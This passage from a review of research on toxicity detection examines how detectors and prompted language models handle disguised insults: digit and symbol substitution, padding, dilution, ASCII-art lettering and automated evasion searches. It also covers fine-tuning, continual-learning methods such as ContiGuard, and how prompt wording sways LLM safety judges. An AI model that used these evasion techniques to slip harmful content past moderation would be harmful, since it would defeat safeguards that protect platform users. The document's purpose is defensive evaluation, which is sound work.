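| Tweets, trained on one search method | 72.2% | 11.2% | 0.730 | 0.738 |
| Tweets, trained on five search methods | 72.2% | 6.1% | 0.730 | 0.685 |

The improvement is large on tweets, but on Jigsaw comments the program still succeeded more than half the time. One possible reason is that Jigsaw comments are much longer and offer more words to alter, but the two groups of detectors also differ in other ways.

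Retraining also forced the attacking program to change more words, which the success rates don't show. After the detector was retrained on examples from one search method, the program had to alter 33% of the words in a tweet on average, up from 19%, and 13% of the words in a Jigsaw comment, up from 7%. Heavier changes are presumably harder for people to read, so some of the remaining successes may be useless as disguises, though nobody checked this with readers.

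These experiments support Yang and colleagues' view that fine-tuning can help BERT-family detectors, at least on disguises like those in the training data. A detector can recover most of its lost accuracy against samples made in advance, but it recovers less against a program that keeps searching for new disguises.

### What it cost

Fine-tuning on disguised text usually does little harm to accuracy on ordinary text. In *TaeBench*, with balanced data, F1 on ordinary comments rose by 0.7 points for DistilBERT and fell by 1.7 for Detoxify. Górski and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.898 without disguised training samples, 0.900 with them and 0.896 with a more aggressive version. They rebalanced the training data at the same time, so the disguised samples may not account for these small differences.

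The exception is the tweet detector that Bespalov and colleagues trained on samples from five search methods. It was the hardest to fool, but its ordinary F1 fell from 0.730 to 0.685, and its recall, averaged over the three classes, fell from 0.710 to 0.641. They attribute these drops to the larger number of disguised samples.

Part of that loss may come from badly set thresholds. The detector's AUC barely fell, from 0.935 to 0.932. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it measures ranking and doesn't depend on any threshold. When the ranking is nearly as good as before but the decisions are clearly worse, the thresholds are probably in the wrong place. Resetting them might recover some of the lost F1, but Bespalov and colleagues didn't report trying this.

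Fine-tuning needs little data by machine-learning standards. DynEscape has 2,584 training comments for each disguise, and even these may be more than necessary. Kang and colleagues' newer system, ContiGuard, still performed well when trained on 20% of them, or about 500 comments, which took about nine minutes for each disguise. On NoisyHate, a collection of disguised comments written by people, it did better when trained on 20% to 60% of DynEscape's data than on all of it. Kang and colleagues attribute this to how extreme DynEscape's disguises are.

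Computing time depends mainly on how engineers make the samples. Random changes take almost none. For one detector, Zhu and colleagues report that running twenty search programs took about 30 hours on the toxic comments in Jigsaw's test set and 406 hours on the harmless ones, which are about twenty times as numerous. This may be why their data has so few harmless samples. Training time increases less, since the disguised comments added only about 13% to Jigsaw's 1.48 million training comments.

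### When a new disguise turns up

A platform will want to train its detector on new disguises as users invent them. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material, so updating the detector on the new samples alone can make it worse at recognizing older disguises. When Kang and colleagues trained BERT on the nine disguises one after another, its final average accuracy over all nine was 65.6%, compared with 86.4% when they trained it on all nine together. Its accuracy on the first disguise it learned ended at 54%, close to guessing. Their later paper gives an average of 79.5% for what appears to be the same training order, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

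ContiGuard limits this loss by keeping a few samples of each old disguise and mixing them into the new training data. It also has its own consistency penalty, which compares the vectors that the old and new versions of the detector produce for those samples. ContiGuard averaged 86.5% after all nine disguises, compared with 84.7% without the old samples and 84.9% without the penalty. The average fell more, to 82.0%, when the detector was not given a language model's guess at each comment's meaning. A platform that has kept its old samples can instead retrain on everything at once, which averaged 85.9% in the same experiment without a language model.

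## Does the gain carry over to disguises left out of training?

Nearly all of these gains come from tests on kinds of disguise that were also in the training data, but a platform's users can use others. Researchers can simulate a new disguise by leaving one family of disguises, usually called the held-out family, out of training and then testing on it.

### Training on one disguise and testing on the rest

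Kang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each of their nine BERT detectors on a different DynEscape disguise, then tested every detector on all nine disguises. The table's rows show the training disguise, and its columns show the test disguise. "Intro" puts an invented self-introduction before the comment, and "Words" puts random harmless words there. The figures are accuracies in percent, and guessing would score 50%. The last column, calculated from the others, is each detector's average accuracy on the eight disguises it wasn't trained on.

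| Trained on | Add | Repeat | Swap | Drop | Substitute | Cover | Abbreviate | Intro | Words | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | **81.2** | 74.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 72.3 | 77.9 | 69.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.4 |
| Repeat | 50.0 | **83.9** | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Swap | 52.0 | 51.1 | **85.8** | 80.0 | 52.9 | 62.7 | 73.4 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
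| Drop | 79.5 | 60.2 | 80.8 | **84.9** | 72.0 | 79.8 | 72.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 68.1 |
| Substitute | 53.7 | 68.5 | 63.9 | 67.5 | **81.0** | 57.4 | 60.7 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Cover | 73.7 | 76.3 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 74.0 | **84.1** | 70.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.4 |
| Abbreviate | 58.3 | 73.1 | 79.7 | 77.2 | 68.6 | 72.6 | **80.5** | 50.0 | 51.3 | 66.3 |
| Intro | 50.8 | 53.9 | 64.9 | 70.3 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 53.8 | **92.7** | 89.7 | 61.7 |
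| Words | 50.8 | 58.4 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 51.1 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 91.9 | **90.8** | 59.8 |

The nine scores in bold average 85.0%. The other 72 average 61.8%, and 27 of them are within three points of guessing. The original version of Detoxify, trained on ordinary Jigsaw comments, averaged 62.8% on the same test sets. So training on a different disguise from the one tested was, on average, no better than training on ordinary comments, though the comparison is rough because Detoxify had far more training data.

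The gain carries over better between closely related disguises. A detector trained on either of the two padding disguises scored about 90% on the other. The seven detectors trained on altered words scored at most 51.3% on padded comments. They averaged 66.0% on one another's disguises, with scores from 50.0% to 80.8%.

The benefit can also run in one direction only. A detector trained on dropped letters scored 79.5% on added characters, but one trained on added characters scored only 61.7% on dropped letters. In an extreme case, four of the other detectors scored between 68% and 76% on repeated letters, while the detector trained on repeated letters was at chance on everything else. It may have learned a narrow cue, such as the unusual pieces that doubled letters produce, but Kang and colleagues didn't investigate this.

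### What a score of exactly 50% means

Eleven of the 72 scores are exactly 50.00%, or 647 correct out of 1,294. The most likely explanation is that the detector gave every comment in the test set the same label. The paper doesn't report which label.

Such a detector may still score toxic comments higher than harmless ones. Suppose it gives every padded comment a score below 0.5, with the toxic ones around 0.3 and the harmless ones around 0.1. Its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 50%, but a threshold of 0.2 would separate the two groups almost perfectly. A platform could find that threshold with a small number of labelled samples, which is much less work than retraining. AUC would show whether toxic comments still rank higher, but Kang and colleagues report only accuracy.

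The experiment probably also exaggerates the failure on padded comments. Each detector trained only on comments with one kind of disguise, but a platform would normally include ordinary comments too. The padding disguises leave the insult in its ordinary spelling, and OpenAI Moderation scored above 80% on both without special preparation. A detector trained on both ordinary and misspelled comments would probably score better than 50% on padded ones.

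### Two disguises in one comment

Users can also combine disguises. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues made all ten possible pairs from the five disguises that change characters inside words. They then tested the five matching detectors on comments that contained both disguises in a pair.

Detectors averaged 74.5% accuracy on comments that combined the disguise they had trained on with another, compared with 83.4% when the familiar disguise appeared alone. When they had trained on neither disguise, the average was 64.4%. The detector trained on swapped letters had the largest loss, falling from 85.8% to 55.4% when the comments also contained repeated letters.

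Some of the individual scores are puzzling. The detector trained on substituted characters scored 53.7% on added characters and 68.5% on repeated ones, both of which were new to it, but 80.9% on comments that combined the two. The combined comments may have been easier because they didn't go through the same selection as the rest of DynEscape, which kept only comments that had fooled a detector. The paper doesn't explain the anomaly, so the averages are more reliable than any single score.

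Kang and colleagues didn't test these mixtures on the detector trained on all nine disguises. That result would matter more to a platform, because a platform would be unlikely to use a detector trained on only one disguise.

### New fonts and new phrases

DynEscape has no layout disguises. The main evidence on fine-tuning for those comes from *Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024), which trained Llama 3.1 to read ASCII art. Llama 3.1 is a general language model, not a BERT-family detector, and BERT could hardly learn this task because its tokenizer discards spacing.

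The researchers built a test set named ToxASCII by writing 26 toxic phrases in 269 ASCII-art fonts, chosen because people can read them easily. They measured evasion success, the share of these texts that a model failed to flag as toxic. They trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on samples that paired a piece of ASCII art with the same words in plain text. After training, evasion success fell from 1.0 to 0.35 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 1.0 to 0.18 for the one with 70 billion.

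They also tested the larger model on two kinds of lettering they had designed and left out of training. Evasion success on these fell only from 1.0 to 0.96. The model had learned to handle ordinary ASCII-art fonts, but this barely helped with lettering built on a different principle.

The results for phrases were also limited. The first training set contained five phrases, written whole and as separate words in various fonts, and the model had trouble with anything else. Berezin and colleagues then rebuilt the training data so that the fonts varied while the phrases stayed the same. The model improved greatly but still coped better with new fonts than with new phrases. It may have learned to recognise the overall shape of particular phrases rather than individual letters. Handling new fonts is less useful to a platform than handling new phrases, because engineers can train on a few hundred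 downloaded fonts but can't list every insult in advance.

These figures need some caution because they appear only in the 2024 preprint. The same researchers' 2025 workshop version, *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*, leaves out the training experiment without explanation and lists the lack of any tested defence among its limitations.

The preprint also doesn't report a false-positive rate for the trained models, so some of Llama's improvement could come from flagging more text overall, including harmless text. In the workshop paper, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 missed none of the toxic ASCII art, but it also flagged harmless text, and its F1 score was about the same as that of a program that gives every text the same label.

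### Why the gain stays local

A detector has to learn a disguise by finding what examples of it have in common. For letter substitution, the number of possible examples grows quickly with word length. If users have three alternative characters for every letter, each of the five letters in "idiot" can appear in four forms, so the word has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible spellings, including the ordinary one.

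A program that undoes substitutions has far fewer cases to cover. "Idiot" contains four different letters (i, d, o and t), each with three alternatives, so twelve rules such as "replace 0 with o" cover all 1,024 forms. A fourth alternative for o would add 256 forms but require only one more rule. The same rules apply to any other word with these letters, and at three alternatives per letter, 78 rules would cover the whole English alphabet.

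A detector doesn't have to train on all 1,024 forms. The one trained on substituted characters scored 81.0% on new comments, so it had learned something more general than a list of spellings. But what it learns depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. The tokenizer probably groups the 1 in "id10t" with the 0, while in another spelling the 1 may be a separate token or joined to a different character. The network therefore has no direct way to learn that a 1 can stand for an i, and has to learn what many different tokens mean in many contexts. Little of that is likely to help with "idot" or "iiiddioot", which the tokenizer splits into other tokens.

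Kang and colleagues offer another explanation in *ContiGuard*. They argue that a detector also learns irrelevant traces of the disguise, such as which letters of "idiot" the user repeated. These traces take up some of the network's capacity and make its output depend on the form of the disguise.

Rules don't carry over to other families of disguise either. The twelve substitution rules can't restore a missing letter, and they fail on any alternative character that isn't on the list. But engineers can work out beforehand exactly which forms the rules cover, whereas they have to test a fine-tuned detector to find out what it covers.

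### Learning disguises one after another

If training on old disguises doesn't prepare a detector for new ones, the platform has to keep updating it. Continual learning is the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks as they arrive, without retraining from scratch each time. The model can forget earlier tasks because all the tasks share the same weights, and the ordinary loss doesn't stop training on a new task from changing weights that an earlier one depended on.

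Kang and colleagues trained BERT on the nine disguises in sequence, starting with the seven that alter words and ending with the two that add padding. After all the training, BERT scored between 54% and 67% on the first seven and about 92% on the last two. It scored only 54% on abbreviations, which came just before the padding, no better than on added characters, which came first. How recently the detector had learned a disguise therefore mattered less than how different the later training was.

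The table of single-disguise detectors would suggest this forgetting, since detectors trained only on padding also did badly on altered words. It looks like the same failure to carry over, in reverse, with older skills decaying because the latest training doesn't support them.

The order of training also matters. In *ContiGuard*, Kang and colleagues tried four orders and reported the average accuracy over all nine disguises after training.

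| Method | Average final accuracy | Lowest to highest of the four orders |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 78.3% | 74.1–80.5% |
| Training on all types together | 85.9% | 85.5–86.3% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% | 85.7–87.6% |

They also adapted eight existing continual-learning methods, which averaged between 63.0% and 81.0%. One of these, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. It reached 79.3%, only a point better than sequential training. Protecting old weights seems to help little here, at least with methods not designed for disguised text.

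### How ContiGuard trains

ContiGuard uses a BERT encoder to turn each comment into a vector of numbers called features, and combines it with a second vector made from a language model's notes on the comment. It is designed to make the detector rely on features that separate toxic from harmless comments, and to keep those features stable as new disguises appear.

First it uses integrated gradients to measure how much each feature contributes to each of the two labels. This method moves in small steps from a vector of zeros to the comment's real vector, and at each step records how steeply a label's score changes with each feature. A feature's contribution to a label is its value times the average slope. For example, if a feature has the value 2 and the toxic score rises by 0.3 per unit on average, the feature contributes 0.6 to "toxic".

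ContiGuard then multiplies each feature's two contributions. If the feature above contributes −0.4 to "harmless", the product is negative. The feature raises one label's score and lowers the other's, so it helps to tell them apart. If it contributed +0.5 instead, the product would be positive, and ContiGuard would class the feature as less discriminative because it raises both scores.

The paper calls these scores probabilities, but the test can't work if they add up to 1. Anything that raised one would then lower the other by the same amount, so no product could be positive. Presumably the program uses the raw scores the network computes before converting them into probabilities.

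Two extra losses use this information:

- **Strengthening.** ContiGuard reverses the sign of every feature and trains the detector to give the correct label anyway. The idea is that the boundary between toxic and harmless shouldn't depend on the direction in which the vector happens to point. The single-layer head described earlier couldn't learn this, because reversing *h* also reverses *w*·*h*, but ContiGuard's head has two layers.
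- **Suppression.** ContiGuard sets all features to zero except the less discriminative ones and trains the detector to answer 50–50. Those features then stop favouring either label, and later training can put them to better use.

The last part is replay, the reuse of stored samples described earlier. Its penalty grows when the old and new versions of the encoder produce vectors that point in different directions. The complete loss is

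*L* = *L*<sub>label</sub> + λ(*L*<sub>strengthen</sub> + *L*<sub>suppress</sub>) + γ*L*<sub>replay</sub>

where *L*<sub>label</sub> is the ordinary loss on the labels, and λ and γ set the weight of the other parts.

Removing the feature learning lowers the final average from 86.5% to 85.7%, a small loss given the method's complexity. Removing only the strengthening gives 85.9%, and removing only the suppression gives 86.3%. Kang and colleagues used the same random seed for every experiment, so they can't show how much results vary between runs, and a difference of a few tenths of a point could be chance. Replay has a larger effect (see the previous section) and is much simpler to build.

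ContiGuard learns each disguise from labelled samples, so it can't be trained on a new one until somebody has noticed it, collected examples and labelled them. The feature learning is meant to make the detector less sensitive to the form of a disguise, which could help with unfamiliar ones. Testing ContiGuard on each new DynEscape disguise just before training on it would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

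### The case for training on many families

The results look much better for a detector trained on many disguises at once. Kang and colleagues found that BERT trained on all nine disguises beat the specialised detectors on eight of them, with the largest gains on added characters (4.2 points) and abbreviations (3.6 points). On the ninth, the invented self-introduction, it scored 0.2 points lower. One network can evidently learn all nine, and the disguises have enough in common that training on some improves detection of others.

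This may be enough for a platform whose users mostly reuse known tricks. Most people who respell an insult use an existing family of disguises, so a collection of old disguises will cover many of their attempts.

Broad training may also prepare a detector for new families of disguise better than the single-disguise results suggest. For each of the nine families, the best score from a detector trained on a different family averages 80.6%, only 4.4 points below the average for detectors trained on the family itself. This figure is optimistic because the best detector is chosen using the test results, which a platform wouldn't have for a new family. But a detector trained on eight families has already trained on the one most similar to the ninth.

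Kang and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would be to train on eight families, test on the ninth, and repeat this for each family. The result would probably depend on whether the training data still included a similar disguise. A detector trained on random padding would likely recognise an invented self-introduction, but leaving both out of training would make the test much harder.

Studies of other text classifiers also suggest that the gain depends on training with related families of disguises. Salman and colleagues trained SMS spam filters on some disguises and held out others. The improvement carried over almost completely to held-out disguises of the same class, but a substantial gap remained for look-alike characters. The training data included altered copies of some test messages, which probably made the test too easy, so the remaining gap is more convincing.

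Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, used synthetic data and a classifier that chooses among named options. Fine-tuning on some kinds of manipulation cut the success rate of held-out inserted sentences from 33% to 3%, but that of character changes only from 25% to 20%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar divide in models that score texts for other purposes, including reward models, which rate a language model's answers. Training against changed words and characters didn't reliably protect these models against inserted content, or vice versa, although reward models trained on inserted content gained some resistance to changed words.

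To address this gap, Salman and colleagues combined several spam filters with different designs and tokenizers, one of them trained on disguised messages. A disguise that breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces for one tokenizer may leave more of it intact for another. The combination worked best when a minority of the filters was enough to flag a message, and it gave considerable protection against disguises that none of them had trained on. This low threshold also produced more false positives, because a harmless message has to get past nearly every filter. Salman and colleagues therefore advise against the most sensitive settings for traffic such as bank messages and one-time passwords, where blocking a legitimate text does the most harm.

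## Can a language model be told in its prompt to look past the disguise?

Fine-tuning needs labelled samples of each new disguise, but a platform that moderates with a general language model can respond by editing the prompt. Yang and colleagues expect this to help little because they think the results depend on the prompt's wording and transfer poorly to other cases. Most of the relevant research varies the prompt on ordinary text, so it provides better evidence about the effect of wording than about transfer.

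### Four additions to a prompt

To catch a disguised insult, a language model has to notice that something is odd about the text, restore the ordinary wording, and judge the result. Prompt-based mitigation adds instructions or examples that help with these steps, without changing the model's weights. The wordings in this table are invented.

| Addition | Example | Step it helps with |
|---|---|---|
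| Warning | "Users may disguise insults with digits, symbols or spacing." | Noticing |
| Instruction to restore | "Rewrite the post in standard spelling, then judge the rewritten post." | Restoring |
| Worked examples | "You are an id10t" marked toxic, "gr8 game" marked harmless | All three, for similar posts |
| Written policy | "Flag personal insults. Allow swearing that isn't aimed at anyone." | Judging |

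A warning in the prompt is easy to add, but it can't help a model that detects the odd text and still can't decode it. It may also make the model more likely to flag harmless posts such as "gr8 game".

Instructing the model to restore disguised text requires more of it. The model has to turn "id10t" into "idiot" without also turning a player's name or a product code into an insult. It could also make the opposite mistake and change an insult into something polite. Engineers can at least read the restored text to see where the process went wrong.

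If a model restores the disguised text and judges it in the same answer, its verdict may not depend on the restoration. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, an account of the survey by Kath and colleagues, reports that models sometimes give explanations that don't reflect how they reached a decision. Engineers can avoid this by making two requests, one to restore the text and one to judge only the restored version. That doubles the number of queries, and if the first request garbles the post, the second can't correct the error.

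Help Net Security reports that putting three to five worked examples in the prompt closes much of the gap between a general model and a specialised one on standard toxicity benchmarks. But examples of digits standing for letters may not help with missing letters, just as fine-tuning on one disguise often didn't help with another.

A written policy defines what counts as toxic. It affects the last step, so it's no use if the model hasn't recognised the word.

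### Where models get stuck

Language models have more trouble noticing harmful text in long posts. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) mixed harmful sentences with harmless ones and found that models identified the harmful ones less precisely as the input grew longer. Dilution exploits this weakness by surrounding harmful text with harmless text. Telling the model to check every sentence might help. Cutting the post into sections might also help, and it doesn't rely on the model following that instruction.

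With layout disguises, the usual obstacle is recovering the hidden text. In their ToxASCII tests, Berezin and colleagues found that models often detected ordinary ASCII lettering but couldn't read it. Warning such a model about the disguise would be redundant. The operator could instead instruct it to send any lettering it can't read to a human moderator, though it would then send harmless ASCII art too.

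The most direct test of prompting a model to restore disguised text is in Korean. For *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), specialists in Korean linguistics collected disguised writing from sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com and turned the patterns into rules. The disguises include misspellings that sound like the original word, look-alike symbols, letters from other scripts, reordered syllables and inserted emoji. Each test sentence combines two to four kinds of disguise.

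The researchers asked four language models to restore disguised harmless sentences, first with no examples and then with five in the prompt. All four did poorly without examples and slightly better with five. The open models improved much more when the researchers fine-tuned them. GPT-4.1 had the best scores overall, apparently without fine-tuning, so the choice of model may matter more here than the examples.

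Lee and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning for detecting toxicity. A detector based on XLM-RoBERTa scored an F1 of 53.7% on disguised text after training on ordinary Korean comments, and 89.6% after training on disguised ones. Small detectors trained on disguised comments came close to GPT-4.1 prompted with five examples, and some did better. The comparison favours the small detectors, because their training and test sentences were disguised using the same set of rules. The result is still useful to a platform that knows which disguises its users write, because the small detectors are far cheaper to run.

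Kang and colleagues prompted gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify the English comments in DynEscape directly. Its accuracy was 85.8% on the ordinary versions and 69.5% on the disguised ones. Without special training on disguises, it scored about five points higher on the disguised comments than the best of the nine existing detectors, but 17 points lower than a BERT detector trained on all nine disguises. On NoisyHate, where the disguises are milder and were written by people, gpt-4o-mini reached 80.1%.

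So a prompted model can recognise a good deal of disguised text. But Kang and colleagues give only one score for each dataset, which isn't enough to tell how much a better or worse prompt would have changed the result.

### Explaining a word and changing the rules

Some disguises work because the model has never seen the word. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether an explanation in the prompt fixes this. They had people write 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, near the end of most of the models' training data. Each request was written so that a reader couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing the new term. Thirteen models, three of them specialised in safety, classified the requests with and without a short explanation.

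Adding the explanation to the prompt raised F1 by 0.06 on average. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explanations taken from other requests did no noticeable harm, which suggests that the models were using the content and not just reacting to a longer prompt.

Explaining local terms did not consistently help on a second dataset, which had requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Alloula and colleagues think most of the models had already learned these terms. They also found that the models' verdicts changed more often when a request contained words that are rare in web text.

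Abbreviations such as "BTM" pose the same problem as disguised text, although new slang isn't quite a disguise. These results suggest that explaining an abbreviation in the prompt would mainly help models that don't already know it, and somebody still has to notice the abbreviation first.

Written policies had much less effect. The models were about as accurate with no policy as with the researchers' standard one, presumably because the policy resembled what the models had learned in training. The researchers then tried a version that allowed any mention of self-harm but prohibited all sexual content, and another that prohibited even neutral information on sensitive subjects. In the multilingual dataset, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new rules, but they changed about 5%.

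The models could understand the rules well enough. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked the models to sort the same requests into "1" and "2" by the same definitions, the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often as they had with the safety wording. Most models also did well with an absurd policy that prohibited only ball sports. The exceptions included two specialised safety models, Llama Guard and Nemotron, which had trouble allowing harmful requests that had nothing to do with sport.

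This resistance is less of a problem for disguises, because an instruction to treat "id10t" as "idiot" doesn't contradict anything a model has learned about toxicity. It is more likely to affect a platform with unusual rules, such as a game that allows friendly insults between teammates.

### One text, many wordings

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested how much wording matters by keeping the texts fixed and varying only the prompt. It ran four older open models on three sets of harmful and harmless texts, and recorded whether each model's main fault on each set was flagging harmless texts or missing harmful ones. Paraphrasing the policy in the prompt left the main fault the same in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and text set.

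The size of the fault was less stable. In one case, the share of harmless texts that a model flagged fell from 97% to 49% after the paraphrase. Swapping the answer letters, so that "A" meant harmless instead of harmful, reversed the main fault in four combinations, all involving the same two models. Their answers in these combinations were therefore partly due to a bias toward one letter, regardless of the post.

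Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, compared more wordings on a single judge model. Zhang collected six language models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under twelve prompts with the same definition of harm. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim analysis or an overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge, and each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

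The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Most of this variation came from the prompt's wording rather than its persona or type of analysis, since prompts of the same type differed by up to 20.1 points. Zhang had no human labels for the replies, so the experiment can't show which prompt gave the right judgments.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for toxicity. A quarter of the requests concerned copyright, where the share of harmful replies varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Harassment, the category closest to toxic comments, had only 25 requests, and the judge found no harmful replies to them under any prompt, so the lack of variation there isn't evidence of stability.

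### Taking out the noise

A language model can also give different verdicts when nothing in its prompt has changed. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this by running identical prompts three times, with the randomness setting at zero. They then reworded the policy and calculated

excess changes = changes after rewording − changes between identical runs

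If rewording changes 9% of the verdicts and identical runs differ on 7%, only the difference of 2 percentage points is attributed to the wording. Three people checked sample rewordings on six aspects of meaning, such as which exceptions apply and how much risk is acceptable, and all three had to agree that none of these had changed. The texts were logs of AI agents carrying out tasks, not toxic comments.

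The table gives percentages of verdicts. The third column averages three kinds of rewording, and the fourth shows one of them, which moves the exceptions from their separate clauses to the front of the policy. The last column shows the results of changing the rules themselves from strict to lenient.

| Model | Identical runs | Excess, all rewordings | Excess, exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
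|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

In three of the four smaller models, rewording the prompt changed significantly more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. In the fourth, GPT-5.4 mini, the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model tested, showed no effect of wording beyond its normal variation between identical runs.

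Weng and colleagues still rate GPT-5.6 Sol as fragile, because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases where only the wording had changed. This seems harsh, since those changes are probably noise too if rewording changes no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. Noise is a fault in a moderator, but a better-worded prompt won't reduce it.

The results in the last column seem to contradict those of Alloula and colleagues, whose models hardly responded to new rules. One likely reason is that Weng and colleagues kept the same risk categories and changed only how much risk was acceptable, while Alloula and colleagues reversed what some categories meant. A model may follow a looser standard more readily than a rule that contradicts its training.

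Results for one model don't predict those for another. Weng and colleagues found that the cases on which rewording changed a model's verdict overlapped by less than 20% between any two models. The ranking of models also varied by policy, with GPT-5.4 mini the least affected of the smaller models under this policy and the most affected under a second one. Engineers who have found a wording that works should therefore test it again when they change the model or the policy.

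### When the measurement is at fault

Concern about prompt formatting predates these studies. Weng and colleagues cite accuracy swings of up to 76 points from changes in format alone, but they also cite Hua and colleagues, who found that crude scoring can make models seem more sensitive to format than they are. For example, if a script looks for the exact word "TOXIC" and one version of the prompt leads the model to answer "This is an insult", the script records a miss although the model recognised the insult. Hua and colleagues found much less sensitivity when a language model did the scoring instead of a fixed rule.

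The results for Gemini 3 Flash depend on a similar choice, because after some rewordings it returned answers that the researchers' program couldn't parse. Leaving those out gives the 7.6% in the table, while counting each one as a changed verdict gives 26.6%. The lower figure is a better measure of the model's judgement, since a platform can fix most formatting errors with better software. The higher figure is closer to what the platform would see if it didn't fix them.

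The answer format can also affect how often a model wrongly flags comments. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5.6% of 28,619 news-site comments without offensive words when it had to answer yes or no. When it gave a rating instead, it wrongly flagged 15.2% if ratings of 3 or more counted as toxic, and 0.9% if only ratings of 4 or more did.

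The last two figures come from the same ratings and differ only in the cut-off, so the gap between them doesn't reflect how the model reacts to wording. A prompt that only makes a model stricter works much like a lower threshold, but if only the detection rate were reported, the model would seem to have become better at reading disguised text.

The objection accounts for only part of the measured sensitivity. Weng and colleagues still found an effect in three models after they subtracted the noise, had people check the rewordings and left out the unparseable answers.

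### Why the best prompt misleads

In an invented example, engineers write five versions of a warning about disguises and test each on the same disguised insults and on harmless posts, some with unusual spelling.

| Wording | Disguised insults flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 3% |
| B | 71% | 5% |
| C | 48% | 1% |
| D | 80% | 14% |
| E | 55% | 2% |

The mean detection rate is (62 + 71 + 48 + 80 + 55) / 5 = 63.2%, and the best and worst wordings differ by 80 − 48 = 32 points. A report that the prompt "detects 80% of disguised insults" would be misleading about prompting in general, because only wording D reached that rate.

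The best of several scores is partly luck. If the test had 100 insults and all five wordings had a true detection rate of 63%, the best would score almost 69% on average, assuming independent errors, and the expected gap between the best and worst would be about 11 points. A gap of 32 points is too large to be due to luck alone, but D's lead over B could easily shrink on new posts.

D may also suit these particular disguises better than others. If the engineers chose it because it did well on swapped letters and digits, its 80% score is weak evidence of how well it handles missing letters. They should choose the wording on one set of posts and report its score on another, preferably one that includes a disguise family absent from the first.

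D also raises more false alarms than B. On a site with 10,000 posts, 500 of them disguised insults, D would catch 400 insults and B would catch 355. D would wrongly flag 1,330 harmless posts, compared with 475 for B, so catching 45 more insults would mean 855 more false alarms.

Even the spread in detection rates can understate how much wording matters, because two prompts with the same rate can flag different posts. If two prompts each catch 62% of the insults, and the 38% that each misses do not overlap, they disagree on 76% of the insults. Weng and colleagues avoid this problem by counting changed verdicts post by post.

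### A prompted model as the detector's assistant

The best evidence for prompting comes from a system in which the language model doesn't decide whether a comment is toxic. Kang and colleagues built ContiGuard, a detector that learns disguises one after another. It prompts gpt-4o-mini to write notes on each comment, explaining how the model would look for the comment's possible meaning and signs of toxicity, why it would do it that way, and what it finds.

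If *x* is the comment's vector and *a* is the vector for the notes, ContiGuard combines them as

*f* = (*x* + *w* · *a*) / (1 + *w*)

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the detector calculates for each comment from the difference between the two vectors. If *w* is 0.5, the comment contributes two thirds of the result and the notes one third. The notes can never contribute more than half, which limits the damage when the language model misreads a comment.

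Removing the notes cut the final average accuracy from 86.5% to 82.0%, the largest drop from removing any part of ContiGuard. The notes raised accuracy at every stage of training, by 3.3 to 5.7 points. Combining the notes and the comment in a fixed way, instead of calculating a weight each time, lowered accuracy by only half a point.

Kang and colleagues describe a comment with look-alike characters that ContiGuard recognised as toxic both with and without the notes. After training on a different disguise, only the version with notes still did, because the language model had identified the hidden swear word. Two disguises of one word can be quite different inputs for BERT, but the notes on them may be nearly the same.

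A single prompt produced useful notes for nine different disguises, which counts against the view that prompting generalises poorly. But the detector had labelled samples of every disguise and could use them to learn when the notes were reliable, which a language model working alone can't do. The notes also contain a guess at the meaning and an opinion on toxicity, and the experiment removed the two together, so the gain may come from restoring the text, from a second judgement of it, or from both.

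Asking a language model about every comment also defeats the purpose of having a small model handle most of the traffic. Kang and colleagues tested a version that uses the language model only during training and then processes about 220 comments a second. It did better on NoisyHate than gpt-4o-mini alone. A platform might therefore get much of the benefit while paying for the language model only during training.

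### Does prompting fail to generalise?

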